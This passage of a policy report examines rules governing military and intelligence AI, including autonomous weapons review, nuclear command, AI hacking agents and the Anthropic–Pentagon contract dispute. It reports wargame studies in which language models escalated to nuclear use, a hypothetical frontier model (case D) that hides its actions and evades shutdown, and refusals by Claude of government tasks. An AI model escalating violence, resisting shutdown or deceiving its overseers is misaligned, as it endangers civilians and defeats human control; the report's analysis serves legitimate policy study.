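Congress has created one safeguard that the board cannot remove. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The committees cannot veto the waiver under this law, and they may learn of it after the weapon is in use. The law also does not cover exemptions, so if a new directive exempted all small attack drones, the army would need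 no waiver for them and the secretary would not have to notify Congress under this law.

### Whether the review has stopped any weapon

Outsiders have very little evidence of what senior review does in practice. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet reasonably inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had waived the review for those that did. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the department would not comment on reviews of particular weapons. There appears to be no public record of reviewers rejecting a weapon.

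A defender can argue that the directive constrains weapons programs before they reach review. CSIS calls the review process "incredibly rigorous", and a program manager who wants to avoid it has a good reason to keep a person choosing the targets. That would be a real constraint, but it would leave no record of rejected weapons, and neither would a rule with no effect. Congress now requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and since the 2026 act these must also cover legal reviews. Its members could use them to learn which explanation is right.

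Two audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, provide better evidence about testing. The directive requires realistic tests of every weapon it covers, regardless of how the department buys it. The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which a swarm of several hundred drones might produce. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the armed forces must test further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

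The Pentagon has an independent test office to check such work, but it cannot oversee all of it. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the GAO found that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons and equipment. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of that route. The other projects did not necessarily go untested, since the services run their own tests, but a service that wants a weapon quickly is not the best judge of whether it has tested the weapon enough. Most of those other projects may have little to do with autonomy.

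The second audit, from October 2026, looked at AI projects in particular. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different project, out of more than 300 AI projects in the department. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically. Auditors asked about six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo:

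- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.
- Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment.

The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those positions, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify who oversees what, but had not carried them out by October 22.

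This is only modest evidence against the directive. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which were never binding. The answers do not prove that an autonomous weapon went into service in breach of Directive 3000.09. Still, the directive requires monitoring for the weapons it covers and relies on the department's principles for responsible AI. Three specialists seem too few to apply those principles to hundreds of projects.

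### The directive's status at the end of 2026

The directive may already be under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

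In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would manage the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). NSPM-11 directs the department to respect the chain of command and keep pace with rapidly changing AI systems, but it does not order any of the changes Gallego listed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Regular revision is sensible for a rule about software, since the 2023 text predates much of what AI systems can now do. It also gives officials who find the reviews too slow a yearly opportunity to weaken them.

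Those officials are gaining influence. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets October 1, 2027 as the command's start date. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. These plans do not abolish senior review, but the reviewers will be dealing with a powerful new command that answers to the same secretary they do.

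### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

Presidents can also set rules for military AI, and these rules have changed faster than the directive. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, along with a public framework for managing the risks of AI in national security systems. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer somebody's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, among other uses. It also prohibited them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to detect whether civilians were present, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff who were responsible for the estimates. An agency that let a drone determine whether a vehicle was civilian, without human oversight, might well have broken this rule.

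For a list of other "high-impact" uses, the framework required agencies to assess the risks beforehand, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, and monitor it afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices for a particular system by explaining in writing why, for example, following them would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

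NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no comparable list of prohibited uses, and the rule on casualty estimates is gone. It does forbid agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because unlawful surveillance is already illegal. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

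The change to testing is less drastic. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A swarm that nobody can recall in time would probably not meet that requirement. The memorandum also directs defense and intelligence officials to write standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, and calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses. If officials do this work well, it could do more to help prevent an accident like case A than a general duty to assess risks would.

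| | 2024 memorandum and framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A public list, including untested and unsupervised casualty estimates | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Risk assessments | Required before high-impact uses | Left to a later policy |
| Testing | Required for high-impact uses, with independent evaluation | Required in general, with standard methods to follow |
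| Waivers of safety practices | By an agency's chief AI officer, in writing | None in the public text |

NSPM-11 has no waivers, but its public text also has no detailed practices to waive, so the absence of waivers does not make it stricter. The detailed practices are supposed to come from a separate policy on AI in national security systems, also due within 90 days. That policy should be as consistent as possible with the civilian rules for federal agencies, "to the extent appropriate". If it follows them closely, assessments and testing before use could return, probably along with waivers. A classified annex may also preserve some of the old prohibitions, but outsiders cannot know whether it does, and a soldier without access to the annex cannot cite it when refusing an order.

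The 2024 framework lasted less than twenty months. It was more specific than its replacement, but one president could adopt it and the next could cancel it without approval from Congress.

### British policy, NATO's principles and weapons reviews

Britain's rules cover more kinds of AI than Directive 3000.09. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies to AI throughout the ministry, including systems that are not weapons. It would therefore cover a British version of the warning tool in case B, which falls outside Directive 3000.09. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. But the ministry wrote the rules, checks its own compliance and can change them.

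NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and "governability". Governability means that people should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves, which is close to a principle in the American directive. NATO has a board to help members put the principles into practice, but no power to stop a member from fielding a weapon. The principles are most useful as a shared vocabulary for allies that buy or operate the same systems.

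The legal duty to review new weapons has a firmer basis because it comes from a treaty. Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but researchers usually estimate that only about twenty are known to have a formal review procedure. The true number may be higher, since states do not have to publish their procedures and some may review weapons informally. Still, a general claim that weapons reviews already govern military AI relies on evidence from a small minority of countries. One of them is the United States, where Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous weapon.

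| Instrument | Who is bound | Who checks | Who can waive it | What happens on breach | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and US armed forces | Senior officials in the same department | The deputy secretary, for senior review | Possible discipline, but no set penalty | The 2023 text, but not individual reviews |
| NSPM-11 | US defense and intelligence agencies | Agency heads and White House officials | The president | Nobody can sue to enforce it | The main text, but not the annex |
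| JSP 936 | The British ministry and armed forces | Officials in the ministry | The ministry | Internal discipline | The policy, but few results |
| NATO's principles | Member governments, politically | Mostly each member | Each member | Political criticism | The principles |
| Article 36 reviews | States that joined the Protocol | Each state | Nobody, lawfully | The state is responsible to other states | Some procedures, and rarely any results |

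In every row of the table, the people who review the weapon work for the government that wants it. Their reviews can still have value, and the American reviewers at least come from different offices with different priorities. But if a minister decides that a weapon is worth an unusual risk, none of these instruments gives an outside inspector the power to object. In the United States, Congress comes closest to that role, since it can demand reports, hold hearings and withhold funding.

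### Case A before, during and after the attack

If the drones in case A belong to the United States, defense policy covers them best before they enter service. Three senior officials must approve the design and later the finished weapon. The directive requires them to verify that the drones stay within the intended area and that the design accounts for risks to civilians, and failures on both points caused the disaster. The armed forces must also test for unexpected behavior, and lawyers must review the weapon. A waiver would remove the need for the senior officials' approval, but not for the tests or the legal review.

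The United States has serious rules governing autonomous weapons, but they could still fail in ordinary ways. The tests might not include the kind of jamming that pushed the drones out of their zone. The army might install new recognition software and decide that the change was not substantial. Officials might also see the problem and accept it because the war was going badly.

Once a commander launches the drones, humanitarian law adds duties that no defense secretary can waive. The commander must take feasible precautions to spare civilians and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. If operators see drones leaving the zone and can still reach them, they must try to stop them. If the drones have no radio link, or an enemy has jammed it, operators can't intervene, so protecting civilians depends mainly on the decision to launch. Before launching,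 the commander needs good reason to expect that the drones will distinguish a troop carrier from a bus in the conditions at that place and time. The directive helps because it requires training in the weapon's limits and instructs commanders to use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

In a peacetime exercise, by contrast, humanitarian law mostly does not apply. The directive does not count an exercise as fielding, so the drones might never have had their second senior review, though they should have had the first one and at least some of the tests. Most of the constraints would have to come from range safety rules and ordinary domestic law.

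The rules are weakest after an accident. The 2023 directive sets no deadline for reporting an unintended engagement to anyone outside the department, and it does not require the army to ground its remaining drones. Separate Pentagon rules require the military to report and investigate suspected violations of the law of war, but a malfunction is not clearly a violation. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who reasonably trusted a well-tested weapon would probably have committed no crime, while one who launched drones next to a town knowing that they had strayed in trials would face much greater legal risk.

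The state can be responsible for breaking humanitarian law even if no individual is guilty. But the victims would still need to show a breach, such as inadequate precautions, and the army holds nearly all the evidence. American courts generally reject lawsuits over combat operations abroad. The military sometimes pays victims' families, but it does so voluntarily.

Defense policy could constrain the drones much less if they belonged to another country. Humanitarian law would still apply in a war, but many states have no published policy on autonomous weapons and no known procedure for reviewing them. In those states, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tested the drones.

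Congress could fairly easily narrow the gap in the rules that apply after an accident. The directive already defines an "unintended engagement", and the law on waivers already provides a way to send classified notices to the defense committees. Congress could require a notice within 30 days of any unintended engagement that kills civilians, and could suspend use of that type of weapon until someone outside the service that operates it has found the cause. Commanders would want a wartime exception to the suspension, but they would have much less reason to object to the notice.

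## AI in nuclear command and in intelligence work

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the warning tool in case B or the hacking agent in case C, but other rules apply to them. Most nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and intelligence agencies are subject to surveillance laws and oversight by courts and parliamentary committees. Nearly all of these rules concern who may give an order or see someone's data, and few address software errors.

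### Where AI can enter nuclear command

A nuclear command system has to detect an attack, work out how large it is, offer the leader a choice of responses and carry the order to the forces. AI can help at every stage. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile in flight, and software separates real launches from fires, sunlight and noise. Other software can combine these signals with intelligence reports, such as the movements of an enemy's mobile launchers, into one assessment. A language model can summarize the assessment or draft plans for a response. Once the leader gives an order, AI can route it around damaged links and look for intruders on the network.

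A human can make the final decision and still base it on false information. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. A president would have only minutes to decide, which is too little time to examine raw radar data.

False alarms nearly caused disaster before AI. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that the sensors had detected nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles.

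The American officers in 1979 could check a source of information that the fault had not affected. The US military has long tried to confirm any warning with two different types of sensor, and AI could undermine that practice. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each wrongly report an attack on one day in 10,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same day about once in 100 million days. But if one model interprets the data from both networks, a flaw in the model could make both reports wrong together, perhaps as often as one day in 10,000, and officers would mistake them for two independent confirmations.

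Nearly every alarm from even a highly accurate warning tool would be false, because real attacks are so rare. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. A tool that checks the sky for one every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If it wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks, it will raise a false alarm about every two years.

AI might also reduce false alarms. A better classifier might have recognized that sunlight had triggered the 1983 alarm, and faster analysis could give a leader more time to decide. These are good reasons to add AI as an extra check, but much weaker reasons to replace an existing check with it.

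### What the nuclear powers have promised

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, which differ more than they first appear to. The table adds a US statute, a UN resolution and a draft US law.

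| Commitment | Wording | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise | France cited it again in its 2026 report to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty conference |
| United States, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use | Policy that a president can change | Latest public statement |
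| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint political statement | No talks on putting it into practice |
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Policy | In its defense AI strategy |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (machine translation) | Statement of current practice | In its report to the 2026 conference |
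| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Political statement | Latest public statement |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Political statement | Also endorsed similar wording at a 2024 summit |
| US Congress, section 1638, fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the need for "positive human actions" | Enacted, but only as a statement of policy | Law |
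| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Not binding | On the Assembly's 2026 agenda |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Bars AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | None unless enacted | Draft |

China also stated in November 2025 that people must keep control of all relevant weapons systems, but its most specific promise about nuclear weapons is the joint statement with Biden, which covers only the decision to use them. The promise by the United States, Britain and France goes further because it includes the word "informing", which seems to cover the analysis that reaches the president.

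In case B, an officer reads the tool's output and passes it up the chain. That officer is a human in the loop, so the United States could say it had kept its promise. The wording does not require the officer to understand how the tool reached its result or to be able to check it another way. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

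### What Congress has enacted and what it is considering

Section 1638 covers more than the launch decision. As quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, it lists three safeguards that AI should not compromise: the functioning of weapons systems, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. All three concern the path from the president down to the weapon, so they would cover an AI system that accepted a forged launch order. The section does not mention false warnings, which go up to the president.

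The section is also weak as law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* records that Congress headed it "Sense of Congress", and American courts rarely treat such statements as enforceable. It has no penalty or reporting duty. The advocacy group Encode helped develop it, and the group's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while humans keep the final authority, which is exactly the arrangement in Case B.

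The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would replace "should not" with a categorical ban on AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It leaves out a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also create a repository of data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could help more than the ban in case B. If the repository included warning software, investigators could study a false alarm that officers caught in time.

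The draft may not become law. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only reached committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

### The General Assembly vote

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the dangers of AI in nuclear command better than any of the national promises. Its preamble mentions distorted information, shorter time to respond, misleading outputs and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The resolution calls for human control over the whole command system, not just the launch, and urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice.

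The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). At least four of them, the United States, China, Britain and France, had already made similar promises, so they evidently preferred stating their own policy to having other countries demand one.

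The United States voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links this vote to an American objection to a broader resolution on military AI, which the US delegation feared could lead to "a global governance regime". The broader resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported, and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes these as the first talks on the subject under UN auspices. Informal talks are not binding, but they may let countries compare warning procedures without revealing much about them.

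### Language models in simulated crises

A warning tool would probably be specialized software trained on sensor data, while general language models are more likely to help with planning. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested language models in simulated crises between fictional countries. Most of the models escalated the conflicts, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons, and the concern remains with newer models.

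*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most detailed study, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

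Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for use on or near a battlefield) in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, but one of the random accidents Payne had built into the simulation escalated it to all-out war. Eight of the available options were concessions of some sort, and no model ever chose one.

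Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne warns that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have caused some of the difference. The models were also assigned the roles of leaders with set personalities, including one risk-taker, and some of the aggression may have come from those roles.

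Jensen and colleagues ran a simpler but much larger test of eight models. Experts wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Each model recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of answers.

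The most worrying result for a military staff is how often the advice changed when a question was repeated. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear options was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Differences in nuclear doctrine may partly justify that gap, but they don't explain why a model gives different answers to the same question.

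The language a model is prompted in or reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a board game in which their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. Each model played each version 30 times. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. The rate rose to 93 percent when the English prompt told it to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 percent when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese.

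GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Task for GPT-5.2 | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state in a single multiple-choice question | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis of many turns | 64 percent of games |
| Touchent | Win a board game against an unarmed opponent | 93 to 100 percent of runs |

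The rates are not directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. They also vary too widely for any single figure to measure the model's willingness to start a nuclear war, and each depends partly on the game's rules. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move and left civilians out of the prompt, so a high rate there may show that a model can follow a game's incentives, not that it would advise a real president to launch.

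Simulations are useful before a ministry buys a planning tool because they can show that a model's advice is unstable or depends on details an officer would consider irrelevant. They cannot show how the ministry's own version would behave with its own instructions and secret documents, or whether experienced officers would ignore bad advice. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, so they could not establish whether people would be more consistent.

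None of the three experiments reproduces case B, in which humans receive a false warning and have minutes to act. To test it, researchers would have to give trained officers a mix of true and false alarms, some with an AI assessment and some without, and count how many false alarms they accepted as real. A defense ministry may have done this in secret. The nearest public equivalent is the accidents in the simulations, which changed a player's own move rather than the information the player saw.

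### Who could stop the false alarm in case B

Using an American warning tool does not break the 2022 promise, the statement with China or section 1638, as long as a human orders the launch. The Senate's ban would not prohibit this either.

An older treaty, the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, comes closer to the problem. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to maintain and improve their precautions against accidental use, though only as each "deems necessary". The agreement has no expiry date and now binds Russia. American officers who doubted an alarm would have good reason to call Moscow, but if they believed software that reported an attack, they would not consider the objects unidentified and might see no point in asking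 the attacker. The United States has no such treaty with China.

The tool also has to meet NSPM-11's general requirement that AI be reliable, and a similar British tool would fall under the defense ministry's AI directive. But no published American rule seems to set an acceptable rate of false alarms for it, keep it separate from the sensors meant to confirm its warnings, or require retesting after every update. Secret orders may do all three.

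The president and the defense secretary could impose such rules immediately. Congress could require them by statute and withhold money until the Pentagon complied. No outside regulator or foreign government has the power to inspect the tool. If the United States launched on a false warning, there would be no armed attack to justify self-defense under international law, but a legal ruling would come too late to prevent the harm.

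### What governs an intelligence agency's AI

Intelligence agencies have more outside supervision than nuclear commands, although most of it exists to protect privacy. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 regulates much electronic surveillance inside the country, and a special court hears the government's requests in secret. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 as a temporary power and has renewed it several times. Under that section, the court approves general rules for choosing foreign targets and searching their messages. Executive Order 12333 covers most collection abroad.

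An agency that used AI to search its databases would still have to obey the court's rules on what it may collect and search. The court has dealt with faulty automation before. In January 2009 it learned that National Security Agency (NSA) software had been comparing new phone records with an alert list of almost 18,000 numbers, only about 1,900 of which had met the court's standard of suspicion. The software had been running since 2006, and the agency later admitted that no single person had fully understood the system's architecture. The court responded by requiring the agency to get its approval for nearly every search.

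That is good evidence that a court can correct an agency's use of software, at least once somebody reports the problem. But the court acted because the software had used data without permission. If an AI tool searched only records it was allowed to search but wrongly identified a harmless traveler as a bomb-maker, the error might seriously harm the traveler without breaking any limit on access. The traveler would also struggle to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists lacked standing because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

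Congress oversees intelligence through committees whose members have access to classified information. The agencies must inform these committees of planned activities and "significant" failures. A covert action, which is meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, also requires a written finding by the president. When the armed forces carry out certain sensitive cyber operations, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 48 hours. An operation can count as sensitive because its estimated collateral effects are high. American law therefore addresses the risk that a cyberattack will spread by requiring notice to Congress, but it doesn't require the software to be tested.

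The agencies' own AI rules come closer to addressing malfunction. The principles that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2020 include reliability and security, but nobody outside the agencies can enforce them. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This requirement could cover the NSA's models, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon. However, an assessment of a model would not necessarily test what it does with hacking tools on a live network.

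In Europe, a court that governments do not control can also review intelligence work under human rights law. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and review afterwards. In 2023 it held that people abroad could also complain about British interception that took place in Britain. Both rulings concern privacy, and neither establishes what an agency owes a foreign hospital if its software accidentally damages it.

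National laws in Europe also regulate hacking. British agencies usually need a minister's warrant and a senior judge's approval to hack a device, but for some operations abroad a minister's permission is enough. Dutch law comes closest to addressing the danger in case C, because an agency must describe the technical risks when it asks permission to hack. For operations against countries with offensive cyber programs, a 2024 law moved responsibility for checking those risks to the CTIVD, the committee that already supervised the Dutch services, and let it halt an operation under way. The risks are harder to describe for an AI agent than for ordinary malware because the agent chooses some of its own steps.

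### When the attack in case C reaches the hospitals

States have already let cyberattacks spread without help from AI. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software. It also disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and an American hospital group, among many others. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020, but Russia has not handed them over.

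Researchers generally attribute Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. It also spread to computers around the world, but it did far less damage outside its target because its makers had programmed it to attack only equipment with a particular configuration and to stop spreading after a set date. An AI agent needs similar limits, preferably ones it cannot alter, such as a control server that allows connections only to approved addresses. A rule requiring such limits would address the problem in case C much more directly than a rule about who may read the stolen data.

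If the agency is American, the president's approval may make the original break-in lawful under American law. The published rules do not appear to require anyone to test beforehand whether the agent will stay on its target. Afterwards, the agency would almost certainly have to tell the intelligence committees, because shutting down foreign hospitals is a significant failure. The committees could investigate in secret, summon officials and cut funding, but they could not order compensation. California's law might require the model's developer to report an injury, but it puts no duty on the agency.

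The international rules that apply depend on whether there is a war. In an armed conflict, humanitarian law protects hospitals and requires attackers to take precautions against foreseeable harm, including the spread of their own software. In peacetime, governments mostly agree that international law applies online but disagree about what it forbids. France regards some intrusions into its networks as violations of its sovereignty, whereas Britain does not accept that there is a specific rule against such violations in cyberspace. A country whose hospitals were disabled could demand reparations or impose sanctions, but could rarely take the attacker to an international court without the attacker's consent.

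The hospitals have even fewer options. States are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. In 2017, for example, an American appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's lawsuit against Ethiopia for allegedly infecting his computer with spyware. In the attacking country's own courts, the hospitals would face secrecy and often another form of immunity.

An agency has its own reason to keep malware from spreading, because malware that turns up in a hospital is likely to reveal the operation. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010 after it had spread beyond its target. This incentive is weaker for a government that cares little about being discovered, and it did not deter NotPetya's makers.

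## Frontier models supplied to or held by governments

In case D, a frontier model on a government's classified network hides what it does and works around attempts to shut it off. Civilian AI laws mostly do not bind the agency that runs the model, but they may bind the company that supplied it, and that company can ask for safety terms in its contract. Whether these laws and terms fill the gap left by the agency's exclusion depends on what the supplier can see and do after delivery and which terms the government will accept. A dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War has produced unusually detailed court records on both questions.

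### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, and in July it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

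In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording for three months. Meanwhile, in January, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

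Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

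The department then issued formal designations under two different statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on defense procurement, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
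| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the department could no longer support most of its reasons for the designation. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, and relied mainly on a loss of trust. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to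 appeal.

In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department reconsidered that designation and reaffirmed it in June. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the designation. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute about whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

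Lin had given such incidents much less weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation.

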